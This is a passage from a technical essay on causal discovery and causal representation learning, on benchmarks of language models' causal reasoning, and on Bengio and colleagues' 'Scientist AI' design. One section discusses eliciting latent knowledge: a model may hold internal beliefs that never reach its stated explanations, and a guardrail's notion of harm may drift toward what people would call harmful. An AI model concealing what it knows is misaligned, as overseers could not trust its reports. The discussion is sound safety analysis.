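More data often did not help on the real cells. In *CausalBench*, the number of cells made little difference to most methods that used only cells without interventions, and a few did slightly worse with more. This suggests that a shortage of data was not the main problem for these methods. Most of the contest entries that used interventions did improve at first, but Chevalley and colleagues found that nearly all of them stopped improving with about half of the available cells.

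Too little data is still a good explanation in some cases. When Sachs and colleagues cut their dataset from 5,400 cells to 420, keeping the interventions, the program's accuracy fell by 11 arrows. In Sprengel and Velten's simulations, AVICI and DCDI became competitive only with several thousand cells. The melanoma data averaged 160 cells per suppressed gene, with as few as three for some. The yeast result shows that a small sample can be enough to find a few large effects, but finding a whole graph takes much more data.

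Artificial experiments, in which neural networks predict how a cell would respond to the loss of a gene, may not fill the gap. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed such predictions to four discovery algorithms and report that the predictions exaggerate the effects and make the recovered causal networks worse. The Scientist AI's designers also want to train on cases generated by a learned model, so they would need to check for the same problem.

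Computing power can also limit these methods. DCDI could not finish within 48 hours on simulated networks of more than 50 genes. When a method could not handle all the genes at once, Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the method on each group. A gene in one group could then be a hidden confounder of two genes in another, but many of the methods assume there are no hidden confounders.

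Wrong reference graphs distort some scores. Databases of gene interactions cover well-studied genes better than others, so a correct arrow may count as an error because nobody has looked for that interaction. *geneRNIB*, a benchmark for gene networks, assumes that no true reference network exists, because interactions vary between cell types and tissues. Chevalley and colleagues found that two entries in the single-cell contest scored well against experiments but badly against databases. Errors in the databases could explain part of that difference.

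But bad references cannot explain the weak results in general. The low agreement between methods on the melanoma data does not depend on any reference, and neither do the scores based on experiments. Established methods also did poorly on the rivers, even though river maps are far more reliable than gene databases.

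## Recovering hidden causes from raw measurements and from language

The methods described so far start from variables that somebody has already chosen, such as the activity of a gene or the flow of a river. To build an SCM from camera pixels or text alone, a system must also work out what the hidden causes are, which goes further than detecting that a hidden confounder exists. Researchers call this task causal representation learning.

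### Why many sets of causes fit equally well

Let Z1 and Z2 be independent hidden causes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two instruments give the readings

X1 := 5Z1

X2 := 5Z2

Now define two other variables:

V1 = 0.6Z1 + 0.8Z2

V2 = −0.8Z1 + 0.6Z2

Each has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, they are also independent. In terms of these variables, the readings are

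X1 = 3V1 − 4V2

X2 = 4V1 + 3V2

A model in which V1 and V2 are the causes therefore gives exactly the same distribution of readings. The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are the cosine and sine of about 53 degrees, and a rotation by any other angle would work too. No amount of data from this distribution can distinguish these models, but they predict different effects from interventions. Changing Z1 affects only the first reading, whereas changing V1 affects both.

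Non-normal causes remove this ambiguity if the mixing is linear, as in LiNGAM, but not if it can take any form. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources can't be identified from a general nonlinear mixture of them. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind their data.

A modified version of the rotation above shows why. It replaces each cause with the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution, rotates the two normal variables, and converts the results back to the original distributions. A case at the 84th percentile of both causes has normal scores of 1 and 1. The rotation turns these into 1.4 and −0.2, the 92nd and 42nd percentiles. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each mixes both true causes. A mixing function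 that undoes these steps and then applies the original mixing function reproduces every measurement. Similar changes of variable can turn independent latents into a chain or a fork, so the measurements do not determine the latent causal graph either.

### What side information and interventions add

One remedy is to record something else that affects the latents, such as the date or the place. Suppose the variance of Z1 rises to 4 at weekends while that of Z2 stays at 1. The weekend covariance of V1 and V2 is then −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 = −1.44, so they are no longer independent, and only the original pair, Z1 and Z2, is independent all week.

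Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in 2020. They assume that the latents are independent given the side information, and that the side information changes their distributions in enough different ways. Under their stronger conditions, one can recover each latent up to order and rescaling. The independence assumption rules out arrows between the latents, so there is no causal graph to recover.

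Interventions can help even when the latents affect one another. Suppose an experiment raises Z1 by 1 and changes nothing else. In the rotated model, the same experiment raises V1 by 0.6 and lowers V2 by 0.8. If we know that the experiment acted on only one latent, we can reject the rotated model.

Several groups turned this idea into theorems in 2023. Chandler Squires and colleagues studied linear mixtures of linear SCMs, and showed that leaving even one latent without an intervention can make the model ambiguous. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues allowed the mixing function to be a polynomial. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues allowed any smooth, invertible mixing function and did not restrict the form of the mechanisms, but they needed more interventions:

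| Work | Interventions on each latent | What one can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One that cuts it off from its causes | Latents up to order and scale, and the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | One that sets it to a fixed value | Latents up to order, shift and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two different ones that cut it off from its causes | Latents up to order and an invertible rescaling, and the graph |

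"Up to order" means that the method does not identify which recovered variable is temperature and which is brightness. An invertible rescaling can also be nonlinear, so the method might return the cube of the temperature. The variables' names and units have to come from another source.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that these results need several strong assumptions to hold at once. They prove a weaker result for experiments that each change several latents. One can still recover those latents as a block if nothing outside the block causes anything in it and the experiments differ enough. For example, two experiments that both move a robot's shoulder and elbow might separate these joints from the lighting, but not from each other. Even this weaker result would be hard to apply to social life, where an event that changes people's trust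 in a government may also change their income, their fears and what they read.

### A test with lights and filters

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on the light tunnel from the Causal Chambers. A computer sets the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters, and a camera and several sensors record the result. The methods had to recover these five inputs from the recordings. The team chose inputs that met each method's assumptions about the latents, so the only real-world part was the step from inputs to recordings. They also repeated each test on a simulator that gave noise-free recordings.

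The contrastive method, by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, compares data from before and after interventions. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. CITRIS, by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, uses a time series and a record of which input someone intervened on at each step:

| Method and measure | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
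|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation between latents and true inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph (0 is perfect) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² between each input and its own latent (1 is perfect) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between an input and the wrong latent (0 is ideal) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Five inputs form only ten pairs, so 7.6 errors is a very poor result. The contrastive method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the real lights flicker and the camera adds noise. Since the method did fairly well without this noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise. CITRIS failed on both kinds of recording, so noise cannot be the main explanation for its failure. The team left out a model-selection step used in the original work because that step requires knowing the true inputs.

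The third method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, looks for inputs that affect two different kinds of recording. It recovered the colours from the images and the light sensors, even though these sensors broke one of its theoretical conditions. But it could not recover a filter's angle from the images and a sensor that measured that angle almost directly. The dimming depends only on the difference between the filters' angles, so each angle has to be inferred from a halo of reflections at the edge of the image. The images did contain enough information, because a network trained on the correct angles could read them from the images. The team could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

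The score of 0.891 may also be misleadingly high. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that when the latents are correlated, this correlation measure can reach 0.97 for a representation that has not identified them. For example, if two latents have a correlation of 0.9, a method that returns two near-copies of one of them will score about 0.95, although it has missed everything distinctive about the other.

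The later *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the tunnel for an easier task. It predicts how a light sensor responds to the red light while both filters stay hidden, which does not require recovering the filters' angles. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) is closer to the Scientist AI because its latents are true-or-false variables. From 10,000 images of balls and a seesaw, it recovered the exact causal graph of four latents, but the images were computer-generated.

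### Latents with sentences for names

Each of the Scientist AI's latents corresponds to a sentence, so it has a name from the start. A trained model called the Explainer proposes sentences that might explain a record, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Under Requirement 4.6 of the design by Bengio and colleagues, when a record contains someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposed explanations. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of someone saying that the Earth is flat. The system must assign a probability to the Earth being flat, but it may find a better explanation for the remark, such as that the speaker belongs to a group that shares this false belief. The requirement gives the Predictor practice with factual statements on topics where the data contain only people's claims.

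Naming a variable does not determine what it means. Suppose it rains in a village on 30% of days, and three independent witnesses each report correctly 80% of the time. Their reports fit equally well with a model in which the variable named "it rained" is true on the 70% of days that were dry and each witness is wrong 80% of the time. Rain gauge readings would rule this model out. Assuming that witnesses are usually right would also rule it out, but the reports alone cannot confirm that assumption.

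Bengio and colleagues argue in Remark 4.7 that a name gets its meaning from all the records it helps to explain. The words "it rained" appear in weather reports, diaries and measurements, and a record in French can express the same claim. Using one meaning throughout compresses the data better than using a different meaning for each kind of record. A model that gives the words an odd meaning needs extra bits to describe that meaning, and must make up for them by explaining the data better.

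Bengio and colleagues' argument also depends on two assumptions, which they describe as premises that need testing. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually give facts about the world a central role. Facts generally cause beliefs, which cause statements, and a single fact can explain what many people say in different contexts. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended meaning of a sentence unless the data justify doing so.

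### A latent that tracks what people would say

The most worrying alternative is that "x is true" comes to mean "people would say x". Let T=1 if a claim is true and C=1 if public opinion accepts it. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that the public accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A writer who mentions a claim asserts it 95% of the time if the public accepts it and 5% of the time otherwise. If a great many writers all assert a claim, we can be almost certain that the public accepts it, but

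P(T=1 | C=1) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

The truth (T) influences the writers only through public opinion (C), so once we know C, we learn nothing more about T from their reports. A model that labels C "x is true" therefore fits the reports as well as one that gives T that label. A model without C would fit worse, because writers share mistakes. Two writers both assert a true claim 81% of the time, compared with 74% if their errors were independent.

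Even if Assumption 4.10 holds, a causal model that contains both the fact and the opinion might still attach the factual name to the opinion. Requirement 4.6 ensures that the explanation includes a variable with the right name, but not that the variable has the right meaning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee the right meaning.

Some of the evidence in Remark 4.7 cannot distinguish the two meanings. People who accept a sentence will usually accept a paraphrase or translation of it, so a latent that tracked opinion would pass the paraphrase and translation tests too. Logic can help when opinion is inconsistent. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, another accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. A majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but only one person accepts "A and B". A latent that tracked majority opinion would therefore break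 the rules of logic, although one that tracked a single careful person's opinion might not.

Measurements provide a stronger test, because 18% of the claims that the public accepts will turn out to be false. But a hybrid meaning could still pass this test, with the name referring to the truth on topics where the data contain measurements and to public opinion everywhere else. The prior would make this rule very improbable if it took many more bits to describe than the intended meaning. But the model already needs a variable for public opinion to explain what people write, so the rule might be short. If it took only three extra bits and fitted the data equally well, it would keep a probability of 1/9. Nobody knows how long these descriptions would be in a real system.

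The intended meaning has an advantage when a fact has many effects. For example, a bridge's safety affects accident records and repair bills as well as what people say about it. But the real intentions of someone who died long ago may have left no evidence beyond other people's opinions of them.

### What remains open about hidden knowledge

This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. The problem is how to make a model's answers reflect what it has internally worked out about the world when people can check only some of those answers. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partially mitigates this problem. Requiring explanations in sentences may bring out beliefs the system can express in words, but its internal activity could contain others that never reach the Explainer.

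Bengio (2025) argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a partial solution is enough for safety. The system might fail to reveal something it has learned, but people could still trust it when it was confident, given enough data and computation. That helps only if its sentences mean what people think they mean. When asked which part of the plan might be hard, Bengio said he could not completely rule out the latents' meanings drifting, and suggested checking them against an ordinary language model. This check could catch a strange meaning, but it is poorly suited to catching a drift towards what people would say, because ordinary language models learn from what people say.

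Under the paper's safety argument, isolated mistakes about meaning are tolerable because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must make 10,000 specific mistakes before the harm occurs. If each had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making all of them would be 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem does not assume independence, but a shared mistake about meaning could make the errors far more likely to happen together. If "this is harmful" came to mean "people would call this harmful", the guardrail could miss every danger that people had not yet recognised.

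Bengio and colleagues agree that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because training does not reward errors for causing harm. Training could still favour such an error for another reason, such as being simpler to represent. They also want the Predictor to treat ambiguity in meaning as uncertainty, so that a plausible dangerous reading makes the guardrail more cautious. This would help as long as the network still gave both readings some probability.

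### When two models must share a latent

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the problem by asking when two models of the same data must contain the same latent, even if they work differently inside. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. For two sets of observations, A and B, these are:

- A and B are independent once we know the latent;
- A alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is B alone.

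The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. We can find it by measuring the molecules in either half of a large container, and once we know it, the details of one half give us almost no information about those of the other.

Suppose one model has a natural latent L, and another has a latent M that makes A and B independent when we condition on it. If the two models agree about the distribution of A and B, then L must be a function of M. We can calculate L from A or from B and get the same answer. Given M, the two results are independent as well as equal, which is possible only if M fixes the value of L. If M is also natural, the same argument works in reverse, so the two latents contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for latents that meet the conditions only approximately.

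This gives a firmer reason than compression to expect a machine to share some of our concepts. But in the example above, let A and B be large collections of text by different writers. Public opinion is then very close to a natural latent, because either collection reveals it and it explains why the two agree. The truth is not a natural latent, because even a complete record of what people say leaves an 18% chance that an accepted claim is false. The theorem would therefore give us reason to expect a shared concept of public opinion, but not of the truth. Suppose each collection also included readings from its own reliable instrument. The truth alone would still not be a natural latent, because it would not explain the public's mistakes, which both sets of writers would share. The truth and public opinion together would be close to a natural latent, but the theorem would not determine which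 of the two the model called "x is true".

### An experiment that would test the language route

Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's output and comparing closely matched questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether someone asserted it. Cases where public opinion is wrong would be the most informative.

Researchers could simulate a society that follows the probabilities above and train the Predictor on reports about every topic, but on measurements for only some of them. They would then ask it for the probability that "x is true", where x is a claim that every writer asserts about an unmeasured topic. The answer should be about 82% if "x is true" refers to the truth, and close to 100% if it refers to public opinion. Training a second Predictor without Requirement 4.6 would show whether that rule makes a difference, and varying the number of measured topics would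 show how much factual data the method needs.

A similar test could use real text about a popular misconception. The researchers would remove every correction from the training data but leave enough indirect evidence for a careful reader to work out the truth. If the system answered wrongly, it could have misunderstood the question or reasoned badly. To distinguish these, the researchers could add a decisive measurement to the question, then ask whether the claim is true and whether most people accepted it before the measurement. The measurement should greatly change the first answer and leave the second almost unchanged.

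## What language models learn about causes from text

A Scientist AI would learn about most causes from text. Existing language models have trained on vast amounts of text, so their results give some idea of how much a system can learn about causes this way. Researchers use "causal reasoning" for several abilities: recalling a relationship described in many texts, such as the effect of altitude on temperature; working out what follows from a given causal graph or list of correlations; and inferring an unfamiliar cause from new data. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the others, and a guardrail that judges new kinds of action needs more than recall.

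### Recalling causal facts

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan tested language models on the Tübingen pairs, which are pairs of real-world variables whose causal direction is known. The models received the names of the variables but not the data, and the best of them chose the right direction more often than methods that analyse the data. This is a different task, since anyone who knows what altitude and temperature are can tell which affects the other without statistics. The pairs had also been online for years. Kıcıman and his co-authors showed the models part of an entry, asked for the rest, and found that the models had memorised some of the dataset.

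Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, ran similar tests on well-known causal graphs from BNLearn, a public collection. Given only a graph's name, the model listed the variables of three graphs, Cancer, Child and Alarm, with a perfect F1 score of 1, missing none and adding no wrong ones. Nobody could work out dozens of variables from the word "Alarm", so this is strong evidence of memorisation. Given the variables, the model also drew every arrow correctly in three small graphs, but this is weaker evidence because a model with some medical knowledge could guess that smoking causes lung cancer.

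Memorisation varies between models and graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano recited Asia, a small medical network, almost perfectly, but got few or no arrows right in the other networks tested. *DMCD* (2026), which proposes arrows from descriptions of the variables, found no sign that its model had memorised the graphs. A model may still have learned something from a graph it cannot recite.

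In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models recite causal facts from their training text. They see this as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because text can state the result of an intervention directly. They describe this with a "meta SCM", an SCM whose variables include causal facts about other SCMs. For example, the fact that higher places are colder leads people to write sentences that say so. A model that learns to predict those sentences can correctly answer a question about altitude and temperature without any temperature readings.

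Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. A structural causal model in which chocolate produces laureates fits these data reasonably well, and so does one in which an unrecorded factor, national wealth, causes both. A language model doesn't have to analyse data to choose between them if its training text already explains the correlation.

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be causal". But they also say that a model counts as causal for a given question if it can answer with the right fact, wherever the fact came from, so accurate recall is enough for familiar questions. More importantly, they argue that a model that only repeats its training text will fail where that text is wrong or where nobody has written about the question.

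### Reasoning from a given graph

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test reasoning separately from recall. It generates yes-or-no questions about all three levels of the causal hierarchy. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each question as having a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into ordinary language. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some questions contradict common knowledge and others use made-up variables, so a model cannot rely on familiar facts.

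In a typical CLadder question based on the vitamin survey, a model would be given the graph, told that 18% of people who skip the vitamin stay well and 62% of those who take it do, and asked whether taking it will increase the chance of staying well. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, the question supplies all the information needed. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out a causal calculation, not whether it can discover a cause.

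Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tested both old and recent models. Guessing would be right about half the time:

| Model | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
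| Random forest | 86.8% | |

The random forest is a simple program that combines many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained it on features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained certain words. It did well because CLadder's questions have regular patterns. For example, comparing the first two probabilities in questions like the vitamin one nearly always gives the right answer, even if the question contains five other probabilities. This shortcut would fail on the dangerous-drug example, in which patients who take the drug survive more often even though the drug lowers survival overall.

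When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" turned GPT-5.2's answer from always right to almost always wrong.

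Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. Some of their results do not fit this well. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher when it reasoned before answering, although its training text was the same either way. The right answer to the collider bias questions depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects another or if it does not. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right even when it reasoned first. A model that had thoroughly learned the patterns, or one that reasoned soundly, should have found these questions easy. GPT-5.5 also scored 95% on questions that contradict common knowledge, so it was not just reciting familiar facts.

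The models did much worse on CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning with abstract variable names. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. This suggests that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. But every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored so close to chance that the one-word answer format, or the benchmark itself, may partly explain the low scores.

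### Reasoning from correlations

Corr2Cause questions are harder because the model has to work out the graph from independences. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated about 208,000 of them from graphs of two to six variables in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*. In one question, A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other in a closed system of three variables, and the model has to decide whether A must directly affect C. The answer is yes, because only a collider (A → C ← B) fits. If the only given fact is that A and B are correlated, it does not follow that A affects B.

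In 2023, the best of the 17 models they tested had an F1 of 0.33, and GPT-4 had 0.29. About 15% of the test questions have the answer yes, so always answering yes would give

F1 = 2 × 0.152 × 1 / (0.152 + 1) ≈ 0.26

GPT-4 therefore did hardly better than a program that ignored the question. Training on Corr2Cause raised the best score to 0.95, but that model had mostly learned the wording, since its score fell to 0.55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the questions and to 0.68 when they renamed the variables A, B and C as Z, Y and X.

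Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, instead took models through the PC algorithm one step at a time, adding each answer to the next question. This improved the results of five models, even when the questions were reworded and the variables renamed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) finds that models trained to reason before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, do better than conventional models on Corr2Cause. A model that can run code could run the PC algorithm as a program and avoid mistakes in carrying out the steps.

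The Corr2Cause questions rule out hidden causes, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can reason about them. The survey of runny noses, tiredness and dark circles has the same pattern of correlations as the three-variable question, so a model that applied the Corr2Cause rule to the survey would make the same mistake as PC. Jin and colleagues suggest extending the test to hidden confounders, which the FCI algorithm allows for.

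### Finding causal claims in long documents

In real documents, causal claims may be scattered over many pages. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 research papers that each contained a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagrams, then gave language models the text and the number of variables and asked them to reconstruct each diagram. The average paper was about 40,000 characters long, and the average diagram had 25 variables and 37 arrows. Another language model marked the answers.

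Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.535, followed by GPT 5.2 with 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.501. The models scored about half as high on papers that mentioned the fewest of the diagram's variables as on papers that mentioned the most. When Saklad and colleagues gave the models all the variable names and scored only the arrows, Claude Opus 4.5 still reached just 0.551. They conclude that the models struggle mainly with causal reasoning, since the models no longer had to find the variables.

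Another explanation is that the papers contain many causal claims that their diagrams leave out. The text gave some support to 85–90% of the models' arrows, but only 17–33% matched an arrow in the diagram. When a model linked the same two variables as the diagram, it almost never reversed the arrow. Still, some errors were plain. One paper's stated reason for including sunshine, rainfall and farmland as variables is that land and climate are fundamental to farming. DeepSeek R1 missed all three arrows from these variables to grain output and added an arrow involving flexible loans.

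These diagrams also show what their authors believed, which later experiments might contradict. About 90% of the diagrams contain feedback loops, and an SCM without cycles could represent those loops only by using separate variables for different times.

*ClimateCause* (2026) applies similar tests to climate reports, in which many causal relations are implicit. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to propose variables, causal questions and explanations, then links these claims into large graphs. Such a graph can help people explore what the model has learned, but it will include any mistakes the model repeats.

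### Adding new data

When data are available, a language model can supply background knowledge to a discovery algorithm. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on four expert graphs published after the model's training data ended. A language model first proposed a graph from the names of the variables. The PC algorithm then analysed the data, but it had to keep every arrow that the model had proposed. The table gives F1 scores for data with nonlinear effects:

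| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and breathing | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combination beat both of the methods it combines every time, although all three failed on the last graph, which has 63 variables. On the bus data, F1 rose further, to 0.70, when Srivastava and colleagues also told the algorithm which arrows experts had ruled out.

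These results are limited evidence about real causes. Where the original data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues simulated data from the experts' graph, so a language model that shared the experts' mistakes would have scored well. The experts also often disagreed, and the Alzheimer's graph contains the arrows that at least two of five experts drew.

The combined method also cannot drop an arrow the language model got wrong, even when the data clearly contradict it. A Bayesian system would use text to adjust the odds between graphs, then adjust them again using data. If text favours "the vitamin causes health" over "health causes vitamin-taking" by four to one, a trial could overturn those odds. A larger survey could not, so text has the most influence where the data cannot correct it.

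### How text misleads about causes

Text contains reports of confounded surveys as well as experiments, and the survey reports often use causal language. Suppose journalists who see the vitamin survey write "vitamins keep people well" 60% of the time, whether or not the correlation is causal. The sentence is then evidence of a correlation, but it does not help decide among the three vitamin models.

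Selective publication can make honest reports misleading. Suppose that a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if a drug works and a 5% chance if it does not, and that journals publish every positive result but only a tenth of the others. If nobody knows how many trials took place, the evidence lies in how often published trials are positive:

P(positive | published, drug works) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

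P(positive | published, drug does not work) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.34

A single published success favours the drug by less than three to one. A reader who ignored the selection would calculate 0.80/0.05, or sixteen to one.

Repetition can mislead too. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each writer has a 60% chance of asserting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If ten writers assert it independently, the odds in its favour rise to 3^10, or about 59,000 to one. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only three to one.

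### Keeping claims separate from facts

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the dataset would record "a source claimed that X causes Y" as a communication act, with details such as the source and date, and leave "X causes Y" as a latent variable. It would record only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements as facts.

A causal model could then represent how the claim came to be written. The vitamin's true effect influences a study's result, the result influences whether a journal publishes the study, and publication influences what newspapers report and what other writers copy. The model could use dates and shared phrases to detect copying, and registers of planned trials to estimate how many results were never published. Where researchers have run both surveys and trials, it could learn how often trials confirm causal claims based on surveys. If they confirm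 30 out of 100, a probability of about 30% might be reasonable for a new claim based on surveys.

An ordinary language model could also learn some of these corrections, since people write about publication bias and failed studies. But its basic training rewards it for predicting the next sentence about vitamins, even if that sentence repeats a mistake. The Scientist AI's training has a different target because it uses separate records.

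However, discounting a weak source does not supply the missing evidence. If every article about the vitamin relies on the same confounded survey, a careful system will return to its prior over the three vitamin models. It will be less overconfident, but the effect will still be unknown. The 30% figure may not apply to other claims, because researchers do not choose at random which claims to test. If all the sources share a mistake that no measurement exposes, comparing them will not reveal it.

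The records also have to be accurate. A program that turns "linked to" into "causes", or misses a statement that a study was not randomised, will give the system bad evidence. Saklad and colleagues' results suggest that such errors could be common in long documents. People could also plant false reports. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the data adversarially, but separating claims from facts does not guarantee this.

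### Distinguishing inference from repetition

A high score on a public benchmark is not enough to show that a model infers causes. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a question generator private, or at least comparing language models with a simple program trained on the same questions. The questions should also allow the answer "this cannot be determined". A model that reasons from the information given should choose that answer when a question omits a necessary probability, and its answer should stay the same when only the variable names change.

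Researchers could test whether a language model infers causes from data by keeping familiar variable names but simulating the data from an unfamiliar causal graph. If the data include an experiment in which exercise has no effect on fitness, a model that relies on recall will still predict an effect. The data would have to be sufficient to determine the answer, because otherwise it would be reasonable for the model to rely on prior knowledge.

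Researchers could test a model on real causes by asking it to predict the results of trials that report after its training data end, for treatments that only surveys have studied so far. A model that repeats the literature will tend to predict the survey result. A model that has learned that surveys usually exaggerate effects might do better by lowering every estimate, even if it had learned nothing about the particular treatment. The result would be most convincing if the model predicted which survey findings the trials would confirm and which they would overturn more accurately than experts who had read the same studies.

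## Whether causal models predict better when conditions change

A system that learns from surveys and then predicts a trial faces a distribution shift, because it is used under different conditions from those it learned from. The Scientist AI's designers expect causal models to handle such shifts well because mechanisms carry over from one situation to another. A change usually alters only a few mechanisms, so a predictor that relies on the others should stay accurate. This holds in theory under certain conditions, but on real datasets predictors that use every available correlation have usually done better.

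### An example with three variables

Let the noise terms be independent and normal with variance 1, and let

X := N_X

Y := X + N_Y

Z := Y + N_Z

For example, X could be exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and Z a test result. We want to predict Y. A causal predictor uses only the cause, X. Its best guess is X, which is wrong by N_Y, so its average squared error is 1. If a predictor also uses Z, its best guess is (X + Z)/2, which is wrong by (N_Y − N_Z)/2, so its average squared error is 0.5.

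Now suppose conditions change and nobody retrains either predictor. If the variance of N_Z rises to v, the fuller predictor's error becomes (1 + v)/4. The last column of the table gives the error of a system that has all three equations, knows which one has changed and how, and recalculates the best guess from X and Z:

| Change | Causal predictor | Fuller predictor | Full causal model, told of the change |
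|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of X rises to 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of N_Z rises to 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Variance of N_Z rises to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Z := −Y + N_Z | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Y := −X + N_Y | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The causal predictor's error never rises above 1 however the equations for X and Z change, whereas a large enough change to the equation for Z can make the fuller predictor's error arbitrarily large. But the noise variance of Z has to triple before the two predictors' errors are equal. If the mechanism for Y itself changes, as in the last row, the causal predictor does much worse than the fuller one, because Z still carries information about Y while X is now misleading.

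Predicting Y from only its causes is therefore cautious, but it discards information. A system with a full causal model can also use the effects of Y, and rely on them less when it has information that they have become less reliable.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

In practice, the system is not given the equations. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, which looks for causes by comparing data from several environments, such as different hospitals. For each set of variables, it tests whether the relationship between that set and Y is the same in every environment. It returns only the variables that belong to every set that passes. If no environment changes the mechanism for Y and there are no hidden confounders, all the returned variables are direct causes of Y, with a small chance of error that the user chooses.

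Suppose we have data from the original system and from a second environment in which N_Z has variance 3. The best weight on Z is 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so the set containing X and Z fails. The set containing only X passes, but so does the empty set, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. No variable belongs to every passing set, so the method returns nothing. If the variance of X also differed between the environments, the empty set would fail and the method would correctly return X.

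Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant for data such as images, where the causes are not among the recorded variables. It trains a network to compute a summary of each input, and looks for a summary from which the same final predictor is best in every environment. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) states the assumption behind this as the existence of a latent cause C for which P(Y | C) is the same in training and in use. The practical version of IRM minimises

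Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ S_e(f)²]

where R_e(f) is the error of predictor f in environment e, and S_e(f) is the rate at which that error changes as one scales all the predictions up. In the second environment above, the fuller predictor has S = 1, because shrinking its predictions by a quarter would reduce its error. The causal predictor has S = 0 in both environments, so a large enough λ favours it.

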